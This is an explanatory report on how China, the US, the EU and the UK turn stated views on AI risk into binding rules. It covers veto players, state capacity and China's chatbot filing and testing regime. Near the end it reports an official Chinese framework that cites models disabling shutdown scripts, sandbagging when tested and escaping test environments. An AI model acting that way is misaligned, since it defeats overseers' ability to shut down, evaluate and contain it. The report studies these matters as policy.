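# How political systems turn official views on AI risk into binding rules

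## What it takes for an official view to become a binding rule

An official view is a position on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that a government, ruling party or leader states in a speech, plan, report or declaration. A binding rule is a requirement with a legal basis, a named party that must comply, and a penalty or order if that party does not. China, the United States, the European Union and other governments in Europe and East Asia have published official views on AI risk. Some have turned much of what they said into binding rules for the companies that develop AI, while others have imposed binding rules on almost no one.

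The wording of a government's view on AI risk is a poor guide to whether it will make that view binding. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control, according to *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a report by the state news agency, Xinhua. Four months later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, put the same principle to a parliamentary committee. AI that could build itself without human control would be "a dangerous tipping point", he said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office. China already requires providers to label AI-generated content. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, but announced no law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. His government was willing to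 compel companies on cyber security, and the same statement promised a bill with a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks and tougher fines for firms that cut corners.

Official views also differ more than a few shared phrases suggest. At the United Nations in September 2026, US president Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI but conceded that the technology "brings challenges" (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He also promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice and refused to "stifle growth" (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported the same day that the UK had not signed a Finland-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control, the principle that Burnham pressed on other nations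 in November.

### From speech to enforcement

A speech is easy for a government to give, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. Guidance is more specific because it describes good practice, but companies may ignore it. The White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights was guidance. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which turned a similar view of AI as a source of risk into legal conditions for entering the European market.

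A technical standard sets out how to measure or document something, such as how to test a model before release. It binds a company only when a law, a contract or a regulator makes it compulsory. An executive order is an instruction from a president to the executive branch. Agencies must obey it at once, but it binds private companies only through powers that the constitution or an earlier statute gave the president. A legislature passes a statute, which can create new duties and penalties. Enforcement comes last, when an agency finds a breach and fines someone or orders the breach to stop.

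Governments do not take these steps in a fixed order. A ministry with wide powers under an old law can bind companies without a new statute, and a legislature can pass a statute that no agency has the staff to enforce.

Governments stop on the lower steps partly for mundane reasons. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), an interview study of AI policy in the US state of North Carolina, found that officials favoured instruments that the executive could adopt quickly and the public could see. Binding recourse, meaning a legal remedy for people whom an AI system harms, fitted these preferences less well because it needed definitions and statutory authority, and its value would show mainly after a harm had happened. One interviewee recalled how hard it was to define high-risk data. Another named litigation as one of the two big challenges for AI, since a state statute has to survive in court, including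 against federal challenge. The study covers only one state and looks at government AI policy more broadly than frontier models, but these obstacles do not seem specific to North Carolina.

Three questions help distinguish a binding rule from a voluntary commitment: who must comply, under what legal authority, and with what penalty. A fourth question, who can repeal the rule, bears on how long it is likely to last. China's labelling requirement has an answer to all four. The safety promises that leading American AI companies made to the White House in 2023 name who should act, but they are voluntary commitments. No statute backs them, no court or agency can enforce them as law, and a company faces no penalty for breaking one. Even a fully binding rule may not last, since the next president can revoke a presidential order. A developer planning a model two years ahead should therefore consider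 who can repeal a rule when deciding how seriously to take it.

### State capacity

A view might fail to become a rule because the government cannot carry it out. State capacity is a government's ability to put its decisions into effect, through expert staff, information, money, legal authority and enforcement. Discussions of it usually start with a distinction from *The autonomous power of the state*, by the sociologist Michael Mann (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that a state elite can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and implement decisions across the whole territory.

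Mann's illustration is the Red Queen of *Alice*, who can shout "off with his head" and have her way, provided the person is at hand. Many historical rulers had that kind of power, and their subjects could escape it by staying out of sight. A modern democracy cannot behead anyone on a whim, but it taxes wages at source, stores a vast amount of information about its residents and can enforce its will almost anywhere within a day. Mann called such states "despotically weak" and "infrastructurally strong". Crossing the two kinds of power gives four ideal types:

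| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, ancient Egypt | Authoritarian: the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany tend towards it |

Issuing an AI rule and enforcing it require different powers. A government may be able to decree a testing requirement overnight but lack engineers who can tell whether a company's test was any good, or it may have excellent engineers but no legal authority to make a company hand over a model.

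Mann also suspected that despotic and infrastructural power can trade off. He thought Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach for their despotic power, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as thoroughly as Britain did. He said his generalisations about industrial societies were more tentative than those about agrarian ones. His suggestion is only a reason not to assume that an authoritarian government enforces rules well.

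*Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on infrastructural power, points out that this power can serve despotic ends in wartime, but also gives firms and civil society groups channels to contest what the state is doing. When an agency depends on AI companies for access to their models, the companies always have such a channel. Mann thought capitalist democracies were, at least by historical standards, strong against individuals but weak against dominant groups, and the largest AI developers are plainly a dominant group.

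### Veto players

A capable state must still decide to adopt a rule. George Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defined veto players as the individual or collective decision-makers whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Changing a law takes a vote of parliament in Greece, while in the United States it takes the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override the president's veto. In a later book, *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis counted one veto player in the United Kingdom and two or three in the European Union: the Council of national ministers, the elected Parliament and, for most laws, the Commission. Centralisation, the degree to which one person or body can decide without the consent of others, is greatest where there is only one veto player.

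In Tsebelis's spatial model, each player has an ideal policy and accepts only proposals that are closer to it than the current policy is. A change can pass only if it falls where all the players' acceptable regions overlap. Adding a player can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it, and moving the players further apart also shrinks it. The result is what Tsebelis calls policy stability, meaning that no significant departure from the status quo is possible. He gives the example of the Single European Act of 1987, after which each of Europe's governments lost its veto in areas where qualified majority voting replaced unanimity. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

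A toy calculation shows that adding veto players makes a rule harder to adopt but also harder to repeal. Suppose each veto player agrees to a proposed rule with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A single veto player then adopts the rule 80% of the time, and five adopt it 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If each would later agree to repeal the rule with probability 0.3, one repeals it 30% of the time, and five repeal it 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). The last column of the table shows how often a rule is adopted on the only attempt and then survives three separate repeal attempts, such as after three elections.

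| Veto players | Adopt the rule | Repeal it at one attempt | Rule exists after three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 64% | 9% | 48% |
| 3 | 51% | 2.7% | 47% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.2% | 33% |

The probabilities are invented, so only the pattern matters. A single decider is the most likely to produce a rule but the least likely to have one later. Five deciders usually produce no rule, but any they do produce lasts. Political scientists mostly assume a trade-off like this. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, describes the predominant view as being that countries with more veto players are better at committing to policies but worse at adapting them. This does not make stability good in itself. As Tsebelis remarks, whether people want the status quo to be easy to change depends on whether they like it.

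The toy model fails when the players' decisions are not independent. If all five belong to one disciplined party and always decide alike, they act as a single player, adopting 80% of the time and repealing 30% of the time. Tsebelis calls a player "absorbed" when its preferences lie among those of the other players, so that its veto changes nothing. A French president whose party also runs parliament is absorbed. President Mitterrand was not absorbed when he faced a right-wing majority. He refused to sign its ordinances, so the majority had to take the same measures through parliament as laws, where he had no veto. At the opposite extreme, each of the five players might object in a different fifth of cases. Each would still agree 80% of the time, but one of them would always object, so the rule would never pass. The chance of adoption with five veto players who each agree with probability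 0.8 can therefore be anywhere from zero to 80%, and narrowing that range requires knowing who the players are and what they want.

Events can also shift the positions of all the veto players in the same direction at once. A serious AI accident could make all of them more supportive of a rule, and a landslide election could give every veto to a party that campaigned against the rule.

The toy calculation also treats the proposal as fixed, but in practice drafters will trim it until everyone with a veto accepts. A system with many veto players may therefore pass a weak law where the calculation predicts none. Tsebelis adds that when a legislature is stuck, judges and bureaucrats gain room to act on their own. A single veto player can change policy but may choose not to. The number of veto players depends on the legal instrument as well as the country, since an American president can sign an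 executive order alone but needs Congress for a statute.

### Two senses of politicisation

A technical policy question becomes politicised when parties contest it or when leaders use it to serve their political aims. A country can have a lot of one kind of politicisation and little of the other.

Party conflict becomes partisan polarisation when rival parties take opposing positions on an issue. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how members of 33 parliaments talk about AI and work, suggests that polarisation on AI is still fairly mild in most legislatures. Even in 2026, AI and work took up less than 1% of speeches. Of the broad policy responses that speakers mentioned, 55.2% were about enabling or investing in AI and 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it. The radical left leaned towards regulation, while conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties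 mostly saw opportunity. Across party families, governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to favour enabling AI. If that holds beyond the subject of work, a party may call for binding rules in opposition and then lose enthusiasm for them in office, without any change of ideology. However, the study measures speech about jobs, so it could miss a fierce party conflict over catastrophic risk.

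Leaders can subordinate AI safety rules to their other aims even without a rival party. Wu (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, writes that the Chinese Communist Party views AI as a strategic asset for reshaping China's economy for geopolitical ends. If so, a safety rule has to serve that plan or at least not interfere with it, and the same leaders can tighten or relax the rule as the plan changes.

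Democracies also politicise their bureaucracies. Lewis (2005) sets out a dispute among scholars of the American presidency. Terry Moe argued in 1985 that a president is primarily a politician, who cares less about effectiveness than about having staff responsive to his political needs. A critic held that the Nixon administration's attempts to politicise the federal budget office made it less impartial and damaged its institutional memory. According to Wikisum, a site of reading notes on political science, Moe saw political appointments and the centralisation of policy in the White House as strategies that go together. If so, it is hard to treat politicisation and centralisation as separate causes. Don Moynihan, in *The Personalist Presidency*, argues that American presidents of both parties once balanced loyalty against competence, but that this balance no longer exists. If he is right, politicisation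 also reduces state capacity, because it displaces the career staff who would enforce a rule.

### What governments mean by "safety"

Perhaps governments that use the same words are worried about different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this on official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. They passed a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared together inside it. They then scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information:

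NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two words appear together no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they only appear together. The authors also treated the pairs as a network and measured how well connected each term is.

In the EU texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" (0.52). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the word most closely tied to *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was "stability" (0.24), with "evaluation" and "filing" (registering a service with regulators) also close. The best-connected procedural terms differed too: "conformity assessment" in Europe, sectors such as education and employment in America, and generated content and its labelling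 in China. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. In their view, shared vocabulary has not produced shared regulation because the three are regulating different objects.

The paper's conclusion goes further than its evidence. It finds "robustness" in only 15 windows of American text. Each window is 15 words long and slides along one word at a time, so that count is consistent with a single use of the word in the whole American collection. The European link rests on far more text, although the AI Act's stock phrase about "health, safety and fundamental rights" must account for some of it. The collection also mixes the AI Act, which is a statute, with an American executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative, so the network cannot separate what governments think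 from what they have made binding. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts are not the same as enforcement, and that their study covers only three jurisdictions and only 2023 to 2025. Their suggestion that rivalry and institutions explain less than scholars suppose does not follow from word patterns, because both may well have shaped the words. The evidence better supports the narrower point that when two governments both say "safety", one should check what each of them fears.

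### The explanations and their rivals

If state capacity matters, governments with expert staff and legal authority should turn more of their views into binding rules, and a capable government that adopts none would be evidence against this explanation. If centralisation matters, governments with few veto players should adopt rules quickly and also drop them quickly. If party conflict matters, rules should be easy to adopt while AI is a dull technical subject, but stall or change with elections once the parties divide over it. If rules are subordinate to leaders' aims, they should be strict where they serve the leadership and loose where they would slow growth.

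Three rival explanations could produce much the same record. The most obvious is industry lobbying. The North Carolina study considers whether vendors and hopes of growth shape state AI policy, and concludes that industry influence can work alongside limited capacity, which makes their effects hard to separate. The second is competition with other countries. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, the White House is wary of any measure that could cause American firms to lose ground to Asian rivals. A government with that worry might refuse to bind its developers however capable or united it was. Third, governments may regulate harms they already know how to regulate, such as illegal content or cyber attacks, and address the loss of human control only in speeches. Burnham's November statement, which combines fines for poor cyber security with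 requests to AI laboratories, fits this pattern.

China, the United States, the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan supply nine cases up to December 2026, including some in which a government stated a concern and bound no one. Nine cases cannot separate six explanations statistically, least of all when the explanations overlap. What they do allow is to follow each official view through the institutions that handled it and see where it stopped, which takes the same five questions every time:

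1. What did officials say about the risk?
2. What, if anything, became binding?
3. Who could block the rule or repeal it?
4. Who can enforce it, and with what staff, information and legal powers?
5. Did it change what developers do?

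## China's rules on AI-generated content

China's most detailed binding rules on AI govern what recommendation systems and chatbots may show the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI services, has led the work on five sets of these rules since 2021. The official view behind them is much older than the technology. The Chinese Communist Party has largely controlled which news gets prominence since 1949, and when editors made those choices, it could always hold someone responsible for a wrong one. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the Party turned to regulation because algorithms had replaced editors in making those choices.

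The conflict peaked over Jinri Toutiao, a news app made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app only matched readers with what interested them and needed no editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's flagship newspaper, replied within the month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. A year later the CAC's Beijing office called in Toutiao's managers, and within two days the app had replaced its social news feed with a channel for the Party's account of events. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised after the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes.

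Officials did all this without any rule on algorithms. In Mann's terms, they already had the despotic power to punish a company that was close at hand. But until the end of 2021, they lacked a rule setting out in advance what every company had to do, and the means to check that companies had complied.

### How a concern became a regulation

*China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. Real-world events create a problem. The ideology of the Party and President Xi Jinping determines how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue about solutions, and finally the ministries and Party bodies write the rules. In practice, ideas move back and forth between the layers.

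The rule on recommendation algorithms began as a measure about news feeds and expanded as it was drafted. In 2020 a magazine article, drawing on work by Chinese sociologists of labour, described how delivery apps' algorithms exploited and endangered couriers. A public outcry followed, and within a year the CAC's proposals included protections for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. The rule also gained provisions against unfair pricing in 2021, during the government's wider crackdown on large technology companies.

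The rules on deepfakes developed differently. In February 2019 an internet user posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with one actress's face swapped for another's, and it spread at once. Two months later a legislative subcommittee proposed a ban on fabricating a person's likeness. Meanwhile the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, led by a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The committee held workshops with companies, drafted a pledge for them to sign and collected examples of the technology. The CAC issued two rather crude rules in late 2019 and more thorough ones two to three years later. By then the technology company Tencent had persuaded people to use the blander term "deep synthesis", and the CAC used it in the regulation's title.

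Xi seems to have played a small part in making these rules. He declared in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but Sheehan found no sign that he directed the drafting. State media usually credit Xi when he steps in, but they did not here. The texts also lack the uncompromising tone of policies he managed himself, such as the Covid lockdowns. The lack of evidence can't rule out private instructions in such a secretive system, but it suggests that Xi left the rules to officials, within limits they understood, though he had the power to decide them himself.

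### Five sets of rules

Most of the duties below appear in Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026), an overview for lawyers, and in Sheehan's two papers.

| Rules on | In force | What providers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Keep promoted content in line with "mainstream value orientations"; let users switch recommendations off; file algorithms that can influence public opinion |
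| Deep synthesis (synthetic media) | January 2023 | Watermark generated content; label it visibly if it could mislead; verify users' real names |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; prevent unlawful output; complete filing and any required security assessment before launch |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden identifiers in the file's metadata; platforms must check for the identifiers |
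| Human-like AI companions | July 2026 | Disclose that the companion is an AI; guard against emotional dependence; offer minors no virtual partners |

Each set of rules reuses tools from earlier ones. The recommendation rules created an algorithm registry, where companies submit a security self-assessment and information on how they train and use an algorithm. The CAC then required filings to the same registry for deep synthesis and generative AI. Reusing these tools made it easier to respond to unexpected developments. Officials signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by April 2023 the CAC had published a new draft aimed at chatbots.

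The rules also came quickly partly because they are administrative measures, which the CAC issues with other ministries under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. None of them needed a vote in the National People's Congress, China's legislature. A general AI law would need such a vote. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft, and the legislature put the subject in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but the article gives companies no detailed duties.

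### What a provider must do before release

The generative AI rules cover services offered to the public in China. Filing is compulsory for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to include any general chatbot. The thresholds that services must meet come from a technical standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China. It took effect in November 2025 and kept most of the numbers in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, issued by TC260, the national committee that writes cyber security standards.

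For a new chatbot the work runs roughly as follows:

1. **Check the sources of training data.** The company samples each source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. It samples again after collection.
2. **Filter the data and test the result.** Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type (text, images, audio or video), and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.
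3. **Build the tests.** The company needs a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers 31 listed risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse.
4. **Test the model** on random samples from these banks.
5. **Write the assessment report.** Under TC260-003 the company could do the assessment itself or hire someone else. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative and of the managers responsible for the safety assessment and for its legality.
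6. **File.** Lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing": the algorithm goes to the central CAC and the generative AI service to the provincial office.

Once the service is live, the company must display the model's name and filing number. A company that builds its product on someone else's filed model only has to register the application with a local office.

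Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial wrongs (such as copyright infringement), violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the 31 is loss of human control or biological weapons. TC260-003 mentioned both in one sentence but included no test for them.

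The pass marks are not clearly binding. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which according to Legal 500 is not legally enforceable, although regulators widely refer to such standards when they judge compliance. The labelling standard, however, is mandatory. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, described TC260-003 as the yardstick for the security assessment that the generative AI rules require. A company could in theory ignore a recommended pass mark, but it must still file, and the official who reads the filing will probably consult the standard.

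### A model that fails, then passes

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot, finds a problem and retrains it. The scores here are invented, but the pass marks are real and the sample sizes are the minimums in the standard.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 | at least 900 | 931 | 926 |
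| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by software | 1,000 | at least 900 | 914 | 908 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | at least 285 | 294 | 287 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | at most 15 | 24 | 13 |
| **Result** | | | **Fail** | **Pass** |

The first version scores higher than the retrained one on three of the four tests, but it fails because the standard requires a model to pass all four. It refuses too many questions that it should answer. Some of those questions must be about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by training its chatbot to avoid every question about China. The retrained version scores slightly lower on the other three tests but passes all four. It would also need the right labels on its output and documents describing its safety measures.

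A model could pass both tests while failing every question on one risk, such as incitement to subversion. The question bank must hold at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. That makes 1,130, and in a bank of 2,000 the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. If incitement to subversion gets only the minimum of 50, a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would score about 97.5%. The refusal test might not catch the problem either. If 20 of its 500 questions concern subversion, a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would miss about 12 refusals in a sample of 300, and the limit is 15.

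No company would want to explain such a model to the CAC, and the test results do not oblige an official to accept it. The test also applies to the model's raw output, before the service adds its own filters. But a company can write the questions for its own test, so the results alone do not guarantee much, and a great deal depends on how closely officials examine the filing. In an introduction to the English translation of GB/T 45654-2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

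### Who won concessions

The draft generative AI rules of April 2023 would have required providers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and to ensure that generated content was "true and accurate". No developer of language models could have promised this, since the models sometimes generate false statements. The final rules, issued that July, require providers to take effective measures to improve the quality of training data and the accuracy of output, without requiring them to guarantee either. They also exempt research and development that is not open to the public.

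AI companies clearly benefited from the changes to the rules, although the duty to uphold socialist core values remained. It is harder to tell how much their lobbying contributed. Sheehan found that scholars and officials, as well as companies, debated how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry. The government also had its own reason to relax the rules, because in 2017 it had set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

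China's rules on AI companions became stricter in some ways and looser in others between the draft of December 2025 and the final text of April 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (Concordia AI, 2026) compares the two. The draft covered human-like AI in general, while the final rules cover only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", with exceptions for tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft also required a human to take over a conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The final text instead requires the provider to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact, which costs much less than keeping staff ready to step into millions of chats.

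The industry won concessions on staffing and scope, but the final rules are stricter than the draft on children. Providers need parental consent for users under 14 and must offer several modes for different age groups, where the draft had asked for a single "minor mode". They also lose part of their market, because they may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members.

Companies can influence the technical standards more directly by helping to write them. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax are among the organisations that drafted GB/T 45654-2025, which is less strict than the earlier TC260-003 in some ways. Under TC260-003, providers were supposed to act against a user, for instance by suspending the service, after three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row or five in a day. The new standard lets each provider choose the number. It also omits an instruction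 to assess the supply chain behind the provider's chips, but it keeps the main pass marks the same.

### Enforcement

The clearest evidence of enforcement is the growth of the filing system. Cui (2025) reported in *China Daily* that 64 generative AI services had registered with the CAC by December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025, for a total of 748. By the end of February 2026, the total was 796, along with 481 applications that had taken the shorter route (Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026)). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that the CAC added 72 services and 49 applications for March and April, which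 would bring the totals to 868 and 530 if none dropped out.

The best-known developers file their services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among those filed by March 2025. The totals exclude refusals, removals and fines, so they don't show how many services failed or how often the CAC punishes anyone.

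A provider that breaks the generative AI rules faces the penalties in the underlying laws on cyber security, data and personal information, and regulators can order it to suspend the service. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications. Its targets included services that had skipped filing, could not review content properly or did not label what they generated. In June the CAC opened a platform for public complaints. Legal 500 interprets these steps as a shift from writing rules to supervising companies. The campaign also suggests that many services had not been complying.

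Other bodies enforce parts of the system. The police deal with fraud and deepfake crimes, and the market regulator pursues companies that make misleading claims about AI. Individuals can also sue. The Beijing Internet Court has ruled that a companion app infringed a person's rights by using their name and likeness without permission.

The CAC started with little technical expertise. When its officials first met companies to discuss their algorithm filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company representatives resorted to metaphors. The officials learned from think tanks and from the companies themselves, and the registry gave them a reason to keep asking questions. The CAC had legal authority and could frighten companies from the beginning, but it acquired much of its technical knowledge by regulating, which complicates the idea that a state needs capacity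 before it can regulate.

### One decider or several

China formally has one veto player, the Party leadership, but Sheehan describes ministries that compete constantly to have their own policies adopted. The CAC took the lead because the first rules were about online content, its speciality. It wrote the drafts alone, then brought in other ministries to sign the final versions, which won their support and added their enforcement powers. The CAC does not lead on all AI rules, however. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees.

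Rival ministries can delay or change a rule, but they are not veto players in Tsebelis's sense, because they answer to the same leadership and cannot block a rule indefinitely once that leadership wants it. Tsebelis would call them "absorbed". This would explain why competition between ministries has made the rules more numerous and more varied without stopping them.

Wu's *Techno-Federalism* goes further and calls much of China's centralisation "aspirational and rhetorical", but it supports that description with a 2019 article that predates all five sets of rules. Wu argues that local governments experiment with AI policy while technology companies increasingly act as regulators alongside the state. Wu's examples include a Hangzhou court that has used a program from the provincial government in small claims since 2019, and a Shenzhen court that introduced a private company's language model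 in 2024 to help judges with commercial cases. These examples concern courts' use of AI and do not show local governments setting their own rules on content.

The content rules offer some better evidence for Wu's view. Companies help draft the standard and can write their own test questions. Local offices process the filings, and local governments have begun to treat the number of filings as a measure of success. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government boasted of more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total. An office whose city wants to rank first has a reason to help companies through the process, but it still applies national rules and pass marks. The companies are not independent of the Party either. By Wu's own figures, more than 92% of large companies in China had a Party cell by 2023. *Comparative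 Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) also concludes that China's system only looks centralised, but it relies partly on Sheehan, so it is not independent confirmation.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, accepts that the system is hierarchical and looks at how its strictness changes over time. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Zhang describes regulators who let a technology grow and then intervene quickly once its risks are visible and politically important. Early internet companies benefited from this approach, and Zhang thinks generative AI has too. The drawback is that regulation swings sharply from lax to harsh, as it did in the earlier crackdown on technology companies, which can scare off investors and entrepreneurs.

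Toutiao's history fits this account very well. ByteDance ran the app for about four years with little interference before state media began criticizing it. Generative AI fits less well because regulators acted early. The CAC published draft rules less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and providers must complete the filing for a general chatbot before the public can use it. Regulation of generative AI has been permissive mainly in comparison with the first draft, and for laboratories that have not yet released anything.

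If one body makes the rules, it should also be able to drop them easily, as in the toy calculation with a single veto player. So far the CAC has softened drafts but has kept all five sets of final rules. This is weak evidence that the rules will last, since China has had the same leader throughout. The CAC and its co-signing ministries could still loosen any of them without a legislative vote.

### Effects on Chinese developers

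The rules have clearly changed how developers work. Companies filter their training data for political content, train models to refuse some questions and answer others, label AI-generated content, and wait for a filing number. It is much less clear whether this has made them less competitive.

Sheehan reported that some companies had to make more than five separate filings for one app, each for a different algorithm. A start-up must meet the same minimum sizes for its question banks and keyword library as Alibaba, which is a greater burden for the start-up unless it builds on a model that has already been filed and takes the shorter route.

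The industry has grown rapidly despite these costs. Filed services had more than 600 million registered users by the end of 2024, according to Cui. In the DigiChina forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa quotes the government's claim that Chinese models "spearheaded" the global ecosystem of open-source AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. The government is not a neutral judge, but this claim would be hard to make if regulation had crippled the industry.

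None of this shows what Chinese developers would have achieved without the rules. They also received heavy state support and faced American restrictions on advanced chips, and user counts cannot separate the three effects. There is some reason to expect limited damage, because the rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model before dealing with the CAC, and it does not need a Chinese filing number to sell abroad.

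China's content controls may nevertheless affect users abroad. When a developer trains a model to refuse certain questions, foreign customers who download the model get the refusals too. Sheehan predicted in 2023 that China's rules would become default settings for its technology exports, affecting language models as far away as Indonesia. The refusals could put off some foreign customers, but others may never encounter them because they don't ask about Chinese politics.

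## China's response to the risks of advanced AI

Since 2024, Chinese officials have written about the risk that AI could escape human control, attack computer networks or help someone build a biological weapon. As of early December 2026, they had not published a binding rule that specifically required developers to test for any of these risks. Yet the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) requires providers to file an assessment that covers incitement to subversion before they release a general chatbot to the public. A general reluctance to regulate AI companies therefore cannot explain the lack of a testing rule for the other risks.

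### What officials have said

TC260, the standards committee behind China's chatbot tests, has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. In the first version, it wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2025, it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and it made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. The 2025 version also introduced a system for grading risks and covered misuse in cyber, nuclear, biological and chemical domains. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the American and Chinese agencies that deal with AI, calls that version the closest thing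 China has to an official classification of frontier risks.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the attention to misuse of open-source models but found the proposed countermeasure unsatisfying because it was little more than a statement that assessment of inherited security flaws "should be strengthened".

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems. TC260 warns in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people could become unable to predict or control the speed and direction of this improvement. It also calls innovation and development the "first priority" and asks for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks.

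Senior leaders have expressed similar worries in more general terms. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to keep AI safe. The official study guide, which Xi co-edited, classed AI safety as a public safety and national security issue, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, China's top science official, warned the World Economic Forum that unchecked global competition in AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a probable threat that people neglect. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that Ding also compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. Xi repeated his demand for human control of AI during a visit to Washington in September 2026.

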